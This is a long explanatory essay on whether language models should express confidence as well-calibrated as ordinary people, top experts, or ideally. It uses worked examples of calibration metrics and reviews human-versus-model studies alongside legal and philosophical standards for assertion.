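# Should language models be as well calibrated as people, or better?

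## What calibration means for a speaker who uses words

Language models answer questions in ordinary sentences, which convey how sure the speaker is as well as what the speaker claims. If a user asks for Barack Obama's year of birth, a model might answer "1961" or "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure". Both answers give the correct year, but the hedge in the second gives the user a reason to look it up. Calibration is how closely the confidence a speaker expresses matches the share of statements made with that confidence that are true. Interest in calibration long predates language models. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) recounts that in 1906 the Government Astronomer for Western Australia wanted every weather prediction to come with a number attached.

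People often sound surer than their record warrants, and so do language models. There are three candidate standards for how well calibrated a model should be. Human parity requires a model to be no more miscalibrated than ordinary human speakers. The expert standard requires it to match the best-calibrated human specialists in the field of the question. Ideal calibration requires its expressed confidence to always match how often it is right. Any of these could serve as a floor (the least that is acceptable) or a target (what developers should work towards), and the two can differ.

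### From tone to number

Assertiveness is how sure a statement sounds, whether or not it gives a number. A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the confidence expressed, such as "I think" or "probably". *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes assertiveness from a model's internal certainty, the probability that its computations assign to the answer. Users normally see only the assertiveness. Assertiveness can be measured. When coders scored 800 texts for it, each coder's scores correlated at around 0.7 with the group average, which is decent agreement but leaves plenty of room for two readers to hear the same sentence differently.

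To compare tone with facts, we have to express the tone as a number. The implied probability of a phrase is the chance of being right that a listener thinks it conveys. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) calls this idea "perceived decisiveness" and specifies that the listener must judge only from the response. Otherwise, a listener who already knows Obama's birthday would put a correct statement of it at 100%, whatever the tone.

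Once a speaker's words are assigned implied probabilities, the classic definition of calibration applies. Lichtenstein and her co-authors call a judge calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true propositions among all those assigned a given probability equals that probability. Of the things a calibrated speaker says with 80% confidence, 80% are true. If only 70% are true, the speaker is overconfident at that level, and if 95% are, the speaker is underconfident. Because calibration is a property of a long run of statements, one false claim made with 70% confidence doesn't show that a speaker is miscalibrated. But a judge who assigns 70% to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out true, is badly miscalibrated. A screenshot of a chatbot making one confident mistake is therefore very little evidence about its calibration.

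The simplest summary of a whole run is overconfidence: average expressed confidence minus average accuracy, when the result is positive. It is crude, because opposite errors cancel. Take someone who sounds 90% sure on hard questions and gets 70% right, then sounds 70% sure on equally many easy ones and gets 90% right. Confidence and accuracy both average 80%, so overconfidence is zero, and yet the speaker's tone is off by 20 points on every question. (Human judges show a recognisable version of this, the hard-easy effect: overconfidence on hard questions together with less overconfidence, or underconfidence, on easy ones.)

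Expected calibration error, or ECE, stops the cancelling. The researcher sorts answers into bins by expressed confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. The speaker above scores 0.20. Psychologists were using a measure of this form by 1961, though its modern name comes from machine learning. The score depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries, and a worked example shows a worse weakness.

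### Three speakers with the same accuracy

Ada, Ben and Cleo answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 850 right. Ada sounds 95% sure of every answer, and Ben sounds 85% sure. Cleo sounds 96% sure of 750 answers, of which 720 are right, and 52% sure of the other 250, of which 130 are right.

A further measure is needed to tell them apart properly. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

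$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The 85% of Ada's answers that are right each contribute $0.05^2$, and the 15% that are wrong each contribute $0.95^2$, so her average is 0.1375.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 95% sure on all | 85% sure on all | 96% sure on 750, 52% sure on 250 |
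| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Overconfidence | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.0363 |
| Brier score | 0.1375 | 0.1275 | 0.0912 |

Ben and Cleo are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben's tone never changes, so a listener can't use it to tell which of his answers are more likely to be wrong. If the listener has time to check 250 of Cleo's answers, checking the ones on which she sounded unsure catches 120 of her 150 mistakes. With Ben, the listener has to pick 250 answers at random, which catches 37 or 38 mistakes on average.

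What Cleo has and Ben lacks is resolution: how well a speaker's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score registers it because the score splits into parts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the standard version, which for a speaker with overall accuracy $a$ reduces to

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution}$$

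Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between accuracy at each level and accuracy overall. All three speakers start from $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$. Ada adds $0.10^2 = 0.01$ for miscalibration. Ben adds and subtracts nothing. Cleo subtracts $0.75 \times 0.11^2 + 0.25 \times 0.33^2 = 0.0363$ for resolution. Ada would improve by 0.01 if she lowered her expressed confidence to Ben's level, and by a further 0.0363, more than three times as much, if she then learned to express confidence as Cleo does.

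Resolution has several names. Merkle and Hartman call it discrimination, and Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call it metacognitive sensitivity. Machine-learning papers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, Ada and Ben score 0.5, no better than chance, and Cleo scores 0.82.

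Any model can use Ben's trick. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a system can push its ECE towards zero just by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence every time. A model that prefaced every sentence with the same "I'm fairly sure" could therefore meet a standard that required only calibration. Whichever of the three standards is right, it should also cover resolution.

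### What calibration is not

Calibration is separate from accuracy. The three speakers are equally accurate but differ in everything else. Someone who is right 60% of the time and sounds 60% sure knows much less than Ada but is better calibrated. If Ada's accuracy rose to 95%, she would become perfectly calibrated without changing her tone, but only until someone asked her harder questions. Progress on accuracy can therefore look like progress on calibration, and developers mostly report accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that all nine included results on dozens of tests but none included a calibration figure.

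Calibration also differs from faithful expression, which means choosing words that match the speaker's own confidence. A speaker can be faithful but poorly calibrated, because that confidence may itself be wrong. Yona and colleagues estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers contradict the original. They score a response as faithful to the extent that its decisiveness matches this estimate, so needless hedging lowers the score as much as missing hedges do. If a model gives the same wrong birth year all 21 times, a flat statement of that year is perfectly faithful but false. A listener deciding whether to act on an answer needs calibration. Faithfulness is closer to sincerity, and it helps the listener only to the extent that the speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right.

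### Why tone is harder to hold to a standard

A calibration standard would be simple to apply if speakers always gave percentages, but words carry no fixed probability. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret words for probability. The average interpretation of "likely" ranged from 66% in one sample to 94% in another. "Very likely" averaged 84%, but individual answers ranged from 20% to 100%.

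Several institutions have defined the word "likely" numerically, but their definitions differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it covers 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. Whether a speaker is calibrated therefore depends on whose definition we use. If a speaker's "likely" statements come true 95% of the time, the speaker is calibrated on the climate panel's scale and underconfident on the other two. If they come true 63% of the time, the speaker is calibrated on NATO's scale and overconfident on the others.

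When asked directly, language models interpret expressions of probability roughly as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and their numbers were mostly close to the human averages. The largest gap was on "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37, though people also disagree among themselves about that word.

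But a model that can define "likely" may still not use it for things that are likely. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled average human readings of 115 phrases and used them to convert models' hedges into numbers. For GPT-4o, now an old model, these numbers separated right from wrong answers better than two common statistical measures did on a set of science questions, but worse than chance on a set of school mathematics problems.

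A model might use "perhaps" consistently for some level of confidence, but not the level people use it for. Listeners could learn to adjust for that. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this idea in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* on 13 models and 11 sets of questions, again estimating internal confidence from repeated answers. Each hedge matched a fairly steady level of confidence within one set of questions, but that level changed from set to set. For GPT-5, the typical error in predicting its confidence from its hedge was 0.11 when the prediction came from the same set of questions and 0.26 when it came from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but these were easier to achieve because its hedges all reflected similar levels of confidence. Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order across sets, though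 much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging at all. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for one open model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For now, the difference between hedging and not hedging seems dependable, but finer distinctions between hedges don't carry over to new subjects.

### Three kinds of confidence from one model

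Researchers and users can also gauge a model's confidence from its token probabilities or by asking it for a percentage. Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which a model generates text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a researcher with access can read off the probability of the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging "are not interchangeable", and a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures while being badly calibrated on another.

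Which measure of a model's confidence is best calibrated depends on the task and the language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared token probabilities, stated percentages and hedges in 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst, with models favouring round figures such as 50% and 75%. When the models had to answer freely, hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537, but both still missed accuracy by around 50 percentage points on average. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English, while in African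 languages stated confidence was clearly worse, at 0.561 against 0.429.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, give a strong reason not to treat the token probability as what the model "really" thinks and the words as a report on it. They measured the token probability of the same answer after different prompts. The average score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated. Their main tests used models of seven to nine billion parameters, though the effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion. The words are no safer as evidence of what the model thinks, since hedges may reflect a learned style of communication, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box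 Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to enforce faithful expression, because it leaves unclear what the words should be faithful to. Measuring calibration against the facts requires only a large set of the speaker's statements, a panel of listeners to judge how sure each one sounds, and a way to check which were true. The same test works on a chatbot and on a doctor, because it doesn't require access to what is happening inside the speaker.

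## The ordinary human speaker as the standard

Most of us tolerate a fair amount of overconfidence from friends and colleagues, and defenders of human parity think we should tolerate as much from a model. But "as calibrated as people" can mean at least three things, and a model can match people in one sense while falling far short in another.

### Three ways to match people

A model could match people's calibration in three ways. It could be no more overconfident than people on average over a large set of questions. It could be overconfident on the same questions as people, and by about as much. Or, when it says "I'm pretty sure", it could be right as often as people are when they say the same thing.

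Some invented figures show how these come apart. Suppose half the questions are hard and half are easy.

| | Hard questions | Easy questions | Average overconfidence | Accuracy when sounding 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | sounds 70% sure, right 60% | sounds 90% sure, right 90% | 5 points | 90% |
| Model A | sounds 80% sure, right 60% | sounds 80% sure, right 90% | 5 points | never sounds 90% sure |
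| Model B | sounds 90% sure, right 80% | sounds 100% sure, right 100% | 5 points | 80% |

The person, Model A and Model B all have the same average. Model A doesn't match the person's pattern, because it uses one tone for everything and is 20 points too sure on the hard questions, compared with 10 for the person. Model B matches the person on both average and pattern, and it knows more. But its words don't mean the same thing as the person's. When Model B sounds 90% sure, one in five of its answers is wrong, compared with one in ten of the person's.

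A model can also be more overconfident than the person on average even when each of its phrases is exactly as reliable as the person's. If users ask it four hard questions for every easy one, its average overconfidence rises to 8 points with no change in how it speaks, because the average depends on the mix of questions.

For someone deciding whether to believe an answer, what matters most is how often answers worded that way are right. People learn over their lives how much to trust "I'm pretty sure" when a person says it, and they can apply what they've learned to a model only if the phrase is about as reliable when the model uses it.

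### How overconfident people are

Psychologists usually measure human calibration by asking general-knowledge questions and having people put a probability on each answer. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise the typical results. When people give their answers a 70% chance of being right, about 60% are right, and at 90%, about 75% are. When people say they are absolutely certain, they are wrong about 20% of the time, even though they are confident enough to risk money on their answers. These studies measured written probabilities, but if the results carry over to speech, a model that expressed confidence as people do could say "I'm certain" and be wrong one time in five. Anyone who finds that unacceptable wants models to be better calibrated than people.

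How overconfident people are depends heavily on the questions. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, trace the prominence of the hard-easy effect to a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. That paper reported that people were overconfident on questions they got right less than about 75% of the time and underconfident on easier ones.

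Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, consider regression to the mean the most parsimonious explanation for why people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. People have only a rough sense of how hard a question is, so their confidence moves less than their accuracy does. Suppose it moves half as far, and that on questions of medium difficulty someone is 75% sure and right 75% of the time. On harder questions, if accuracy drops 20 points to 55%, confidence drops only to 65%, so the person is overconfident by 10 points. On easier questions, if accuracy rises to 95%, confidence rises only to 85%, so the person is underconfident by 10 points. Any speaker with a noisy sense of difficulty, including a machine, would show the same effect even with no wish to look clever.

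Juslin and colleagues go further and argue that much of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers measure it. They point to two artefacts in particular:

- **The ends of the scale.** On a question with two options, the confidence scale starts at 50%, the chance of a lucky guess. If a group gets only half the questions right, its average confidence can't fall below its accuracy, so every slip in reporting confidence looks like overconfidence. If the group gets everything right, every slip looks like underconfidence.
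- **Counting luck twice.** Bad luck with the questions lowers accuracy and raises overconfidence at one stroke. Take four people who are all 75% sure and would be right 75% of the time in the long run. On a short quiz, two happen to score 80% and two score 70%. The lucky pair now look underconfident by 5 points and the unlucky pair overconfident by 5, though nobody is miscalibrated.

Juslin and colleagues reanalysed studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions and found that correcting for these two artefacts nearly eliminated the hard-easy effect. They also found that question sets that represent a subject fairly give different results from hand-picked sets, and that difficulty alone can't explain the difference. This may be because hand-picked sets contain more trick questions.

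A developer who wants a model to match people has no fixed amount of human overconfidence to copy, so the only fair comparison gives people and models the same questions. Miscalibration can also do harm even when its cause is innocent. Luck on a short quiz misleads only the researcher, but if people's "90% sure" answers are right 75% of the time because people are clumsy at putting their confidence into numbers, a listener who takes the number at face value will still overestimate their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

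### The replacement argument

Why should human failings set the bar for a machine at all? The best case for it looks at what a model replaces:

1. We should compare a model with the source its user would otherwise have consulted.
2. That source is usually an ordinary person.
3. So a model that is no more miscalibrated than an ordinary person leaves its user no worse off.

Comparing a model with what it replaces is a sensible way to find out whether it has done harm. If a relative would have told the user the same wrong thing with the same conviction, the model hasn't made matters worse. But if the developer could have released a better-calibrated version with little extra work, the user is worse off than they could easily have been, even if they are no worse off than before. This premise can therefore justify a minimum standard of calibration, but it gives developers no reason to stop at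 that minimum.

Sometimes, too, the user would have asked nobody without the model. Someone wondering at two in the morning whether two medicines are safe to take together might have stayed unsure and waited for the pharmacy to open. An overconfident answer from the model replaces that uncertainty and can easily leave the user worse off than no answer would.

The claim that the alternative is usually an ordinary person is shakier, because the alternative depends on the question. Danny Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, says that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web and get both the answer and the confidence right. But the user could have looked it up too, so the model replaces a reference work rather than a neighbour. On medical and legal questions, some users would otherwise have seen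 a professional (the subject of the expert standard), while others couldn't have afforded one.

People who ask an ordinary person instead of a language model rarely choose that person at random. If their car engine makes a strange noise, they ask a friend who knows about cars. That friend can also admit to not knowing and suggest someone else, whereas experiments usually require whoever signed up to answer every question. A random participant in an online study is probably a lower standard than the person the user would have asked.

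That leaves the step from equal miscalibration to "no worse off", and it can fail even when both premises hold. Suppose a user double-checks anything that sounds less than 90% sure. A friend sounds 80% sure and is right 70% of the time, so the user checks everything the friend says and catches the mistakes. A model sounds 95% sure and is right 85% of the time, so the user checks nothing and believes 15 false things in every hundred. The friend and the model are both overconfident by 10 points, and the model is far more accurate, yet the user comes away from it with more false beliefs. (The user has also saved a lot of checking, but by their own rule they should have checked.)

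Listeners also use more than words to judge how sure a speaker is. As Oppenheimer told Bittel, a furrowed brow or a slow answer reveals a speaker's doubt, and a chatbot offers fewer such cues. Listeners also learn from a speaker's track record, so they come to discount an uncle who is always sure and often wrong. Users could in principle learn to discount a model in the same way, but that is harder when, as Liu and Cohan found, its hedges mean different things in different subjects.

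The replacement argument works only under fairly narrow conditions, when the user would otherwise ask an ordinary person, the model's words are as reliable as that person's, and the user can interpret the model as well as they interpret people. If all three hold, the argument makes a good case that models should be at least as well calibrated as people, considering each user separately. It may not hold when millions of users consult the same model, because they may all make the same mistake.

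### Fewer mistakes, but stranger ones

Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared models with people when answering a question at a company event in May 2025. He said that the comparison depends on how you measure it, but he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". At another event he took hallucination to mean "confidently saying something that's wrong", which he said humans do a lot. He also cited tests in which Claude models beat people on factual questions.

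On that definition, the hallucination rate is mostly a measure of accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions firmly and gets 10 wrong. A person answers 60 of the same questions firmly, getting 12 wrong, and hedges on the other 40, getting 20 wrong. The model has hallucinated 10 times and the person 12 times, but the person flagged 20 of their 32 mistakes while the model flagged none. A model can therefore hallucinate less than people by being more accurate, without being any better at signalling when it might be wrong. Amodei may well have been right about hallucination, but that would not settle the parity question.

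The surprising ways in which models err may matter as much as how often they do. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) ran live trivia contests between 17 experienced human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the small Mistral-7b). A moderator read out clues that grew steadily easier, and each side had to decide when it was sure enough to buzz in. This tests calibration through behaviour, because a side loses points if it buzzes with a wrong answer and loses the question if it buzzes too late. When people had the right answer in mind, they were usually more than 50% likely to buzz, while the models stayed below 45%. The models were also typically more likely than people to buzz when they were wrong. Experienced players set a higher bar than ordinary speakers would, and the models' results depended partly on the researchers, who had to choose the level of confidence at which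 each model would buzz.

Asked about *Philosophical Investigations*, a work of philosophy, models offered answers as odd as "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". No human player's answer was so far off. Listeners who know the field will spot such a mistake faster than a plausible one, but those who don't can no longer assume, as they usually can with people, that a confident answer is at least in the right area. Sung and colleagues conclude that models should be "at least" as calibrated as humans, on the grounds that users expect this much and often aren't ready for errors that people wouldn't make. This makes human calibration a minimum standard, and it doesn't depend on the replacement argument.

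### People and chatbots on the same questions

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) made the broadest direct comparison in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. Across five studies, they gave the same tasks to ordinary Americans recruited online and to the free versions of popular chatbots, and asked both to rate their confidence in every answer and estimate their total score. They define calibration error as the gap between the estimated total and the real one, so it measures how well people and chatbots judge their overall performance, not how confident any single sentence sounds.

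In two of the studies, people and chatbots made predictions. In late 2023, 502 people forecast American football games alongside ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. People got 60.6% right and expected 58.7%, so on average they were slightly underconfident. The typical person's estimate was off by 15.7 percentage points, but overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the average. ChatGPT was off by 9.4 points and Bard by 11.2, which was too close to the human figure to count as a difference. In March 2024, 106 people predicted nine Oscar categories and misjudged their scores by 1.66 categories on average, compared with 1.30 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.80 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Only Gemini's lead was statistically significant.

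The football result shows that "the same average" is ambiguous. People were off by 2 points as a group, but by nearly 16 individually. A user who asks a friend gets one person's answer, with that person's error, so the replacement argument supports the looser standard of nearly 16 points. A developer that compared its model with the crowd's average would set a much stricter test.

In the other three studies, participants estimated their scores before and after the main round. In May and June 2024, they guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. In early 2025, they answered 22 trivia questions, and then 30 questions about an unnamed university, with answers that nobody could look up. The table gives the average error for each estimate.

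| | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (out of 20) | 2.95 → 2.36 | 1.47 → 3.67 | 9.10 → 13.47 | – | – |
| Trivia (out of 22) | 3.51 → 3.72 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 2.15 → 1.44 | 2.50 → 2.07 |
| University facts (out of 30) | 4.84 → 4.28 | 6.39 → 6.62 | 1.57 → 3.58 | 1.08 → 1.50 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised, on average, fewer than one of the 20 sketches. Its prediction beforehand was ten, and its estimate afterwards was 14. Some chatbots' estimates did become more accurate after a task, although Bittel, writing for the university, concludes that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. Claude Haiku 3.5's estimates improved both times it took part, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's improved on trivia, though those of its successor, Sonnet 3.7, got worse on the university facts. ChatGPT's and Gemini's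 never improved. People's estimates improved on the sketches and, by a margin that just missed statistical significance, on the university facts. On trivia they didn't improve, and people ended up thinking they had done worse than someone flipping a coin would.

In all, Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of calibration error between a chatbot and people. The chatbots did better in 13, about the same in 4 and worse in 7. On this measure, the free chatbots of 2023 to 2025 were more often than not about as well calibrated as people or better, but the result varied by model and task.

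The results for resolution were similar, with the chatbots ahead in 10 of 28 comparisons, level in 14 and behind in 4. When all their answers were pooled, people had an AUROC of 0.79 on the sketches but only 0.50 on trivia, which is no better than chance. A model that sounded equally confident in every answer would have matched them on those trivia questions. A parity standard that covers resolution therefore needs tasks on which people's resolution is better than chance.

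Cash and colleagues caution that all these results compare average people with some of the best models on the market. That is the right comparison for human parity, but it is much weaker evidence of how models would fare against people who are good at judging their own knowledge.

### Easy and hard questions

Models show the hard-easy effect too. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average but got 79% right, an overconfidence of 9 points. The researchers describe the models as too sure "like people", but collected no human data. Their comparison relies on decades of earlier research that used other questions, and as the dispute over question selection shows, overconfidence on one set of questions can't be compared with a human figure from another.

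Their own test, LifeEval, avoids the false hard-easy effect that luck on a short quiz can create. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability for each guess, so the result doesn't depend on luck. The models showed a hard-easy effect even so. At the hardest setting they were 34.2% confident when the true chance was 9.6%, and at the easiest they were 80.5% confident when it was 92.0%. Some of this could still come from the limits of the probability scale, since a speaker whose true chance is 9.6% has far more room to overestimate it than to underestimate it.

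The average covers two kinds of model with very different results. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 against 0.48). So language models don't have to inherit the human pattern. If reasoning models can mostly avoid it on a task like this, a standard that excuses it because people do it too seems rather lenient.

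Xu, Wen and colleagues compared the patterns more directly in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025). They tested three 2024 models, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on science questions at high-school, college and expert level, and found that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. Claude 3 Sonnet got 89.7% of high-school biology questions right, with an ECE of 2.3 points. On expert physics it got 28.9% right, with an ECE of 55.6 points, which is a much worse case of Model A's problem in the invented example.

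The human side of this comparison is weak, though. Xu and colleagues took the human data from a 2008 psychology paper by Don Moore and Paul Healy, whose questions were no longer available, so the people and the models answered different questions. The results also depended on the prompt. When Claude estimated how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them in the same prompt, its ECE fell to 16.7 points on expert physics but rose to 11.3 on high-school biology.

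Another experiment by Xu and colleagues raises a problem for any standard based on resembling people. They told models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models reported more confidence as experts and less as laymen, but their accuracy barely changed. A model can evidently imitate how sure or unsure people sound without giving the listener any new information about whether it is right. Training a model to resemble people could therefore make it sound like them without making its confidence reliable.

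### One volunteer with a web browser

There is very little evidence comparing newer models with people. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, word lookup (such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book) and facts that nobody could know without having been there. The human baseline was one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

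The volunteer got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Because only one person was tested, the gap of 0.002 doesn't show whether models generally do better than people.

Although the two Brier scores were nearly tied, the volunteer knew less than Gemini but was much better at signalling which answers to trust. The volunteer got 70.5% of answers right and Gemini got 82.7%. The part of the Brier score that depends only on accuracy is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the proportion of correct answers. It is $0.705 \times 0.295 = 0.208$ for the volunteer and $0.827 \times 0.173 = 0.143$ for Gemini. The volunteer's use of confidence must therefore have lowered their score by about 0.103, while Gemini's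 lowered its score by only about 0.040. A standard that required only an equal Brier score would let a model make up for poor signalling by knowing more.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models judge their own knowledge, describes the findings on calibration as mixed and dependent on the task. It also warns that some experiments in which models beat people used fewer than 50 examples. On the evidence so far, good models are often about as calibrated as ordinary people when both state their confidence as a number. None of these studies tests whether models' ordinary, unprompted sentences are as reliable as people's, though that comparison matters most for the replacement argument.

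### The reasonable person is not the average person

American courts often judge conduct by asking what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes applying the same standard to models. Rane stresses that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. A reasonable person would not take that risk, however many drivers do.

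Human parity would hold a model to how firmly people do speak when they know as little as it does, while the reasonable person standard would hold it to how firmly they ought to speak. If people who say they are certain are wrong 20% of the time, parity allows a model the same error rate, but a court-style test could find that the people were careless too. Rane cites *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case about a man who built a haystack on the edge of his land. His neighbour warned him repeatedly that it was a fire hazard, and he said he would chance it. Rane thinks a habit of erratic behaviour doesn't excuse a person, and shouldn't excuse a model or the people responsible for it.

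Contract law is a closer parallel, because it deals with what words lead a listener to believe. In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.* (1907), an employee threatened to leave unless the company renewed his contract. The president told him to go ahead and not let it worry him, and later said he had never meant to agree to anything. The court held the company to the promise, because a reasonable person would have understood his words as one. Rane adds a recent case in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for information that its chatbot had made up. Both decisions depended on how a reasonable listener would take the words, not on the intention or process behind them. This standard is close to the idea of implied probability, and it avoids having to settle what a model "really" thinks.

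Rane also argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number, and that the test is whether a person could understand the mistake, work around it and limit the damage. By that test, giving the title of a children's book for a work of philosophy is worse than giving a nearly correct title, even if the model is equally confident in both.

This approach is vague. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 25 miles per hour, from standards, such as not driving too fast in bad weather, and the reasonable person is a standard. It adapts to circumstances, but a developer can't derive a target ECE from it, and two juries might disagree about whether "I'm fairly sure" was too strong. The replacement argument doesn't support it either, because the person the user would otherwise have asked may not have been reasonable. It has to be justified instead on the grounds that speakers owe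 their listeners some care.

How much care is reasonable also depends on what the speaker can find out. Hardly anyone has a record of how often they were right the last 10,000 times they sounded sure. A developer can compile one for its model before release, and once it knows that the model's "certain" answers are wrong one time in five, it has been warned of the risk, as the man with the haystack was by his neighbour.

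## The best-calibrated experts as the standard

Few people would excuse an oncologist's overconfidence on the grounds that ordinary people are just as overconfident. The case for the expert standard applies the same thought to models:

1. People consult models on medicine, law and other specialist subjects much as they consult specialists.
2. Whoever takes on a specialist's role owes listeners a specialist's care in what they assert.
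3. So on specialist subjects, a model should be as well calibrated as the best-calibrated specialists.

Unlike the replacement argument, the role argument doesn't depend on whom the user would otherwise have asked. If it is sound, a developer owes the same care as a lawyer even to a user who couldn't have afforded one.

But the conclusion is stronger than the premises support. A specialist's care is the care a competent specialist takes, and most patients accept that their surgeon isn't the best in the country. The argument therefore supports requiring models to be at least as well calibrated as competent specialists, with the best-calibrated specialists as a target at most. It also assumes that a specialist's care includes being well calibrated, which needs a separate argument.

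### Matilda's diagnosis

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that experts need more than knowledge to be entitled to assert something. Many philosophers hold that knowledge is enough. *Knowledge and Assertion*, Anderson's critique of Lackey, retells her main counterexample to that view. Matilda, an expert oncologist, tells her patient Derek that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of Nancy, a reliable medical student. The diagnosis is true, and Matilda believes it and has good reason to trust Nancy, so in Lackey's view Matilda knows it. Lackey still denies that Matilda is entitled simply to assert it, partly because experts have additional duties.

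This would be a problem for language models, since nearly everything a model has learned about cancer comes from text that other people wrote. But Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reject Lackey's argument. They point out that scientists divide up their work, so experts often have to pass on things they know only second-hand. Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, agree that speakers like Matilda lack something, but think it is a kind of understanding rather than knowledge. Derek will want to know why Matilda thinks he has cancer and what else it could be, and she can't tell him. Her failing might also be moral, since someone who tells a patient he has cancer ought to have looked at the scans first, whatever the rules of assertion are.

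Matilda could do all this and be perfectly calibrated, for example if Nancy's diagnoses were right 95% of the time and Matilda sounded 95% sure whenever she repeated one. Lackey's complaint would still apply. So the example supports the idea that a specialist's role raises the standard for assertion, but it doesn't show that calibration is part of that standard.

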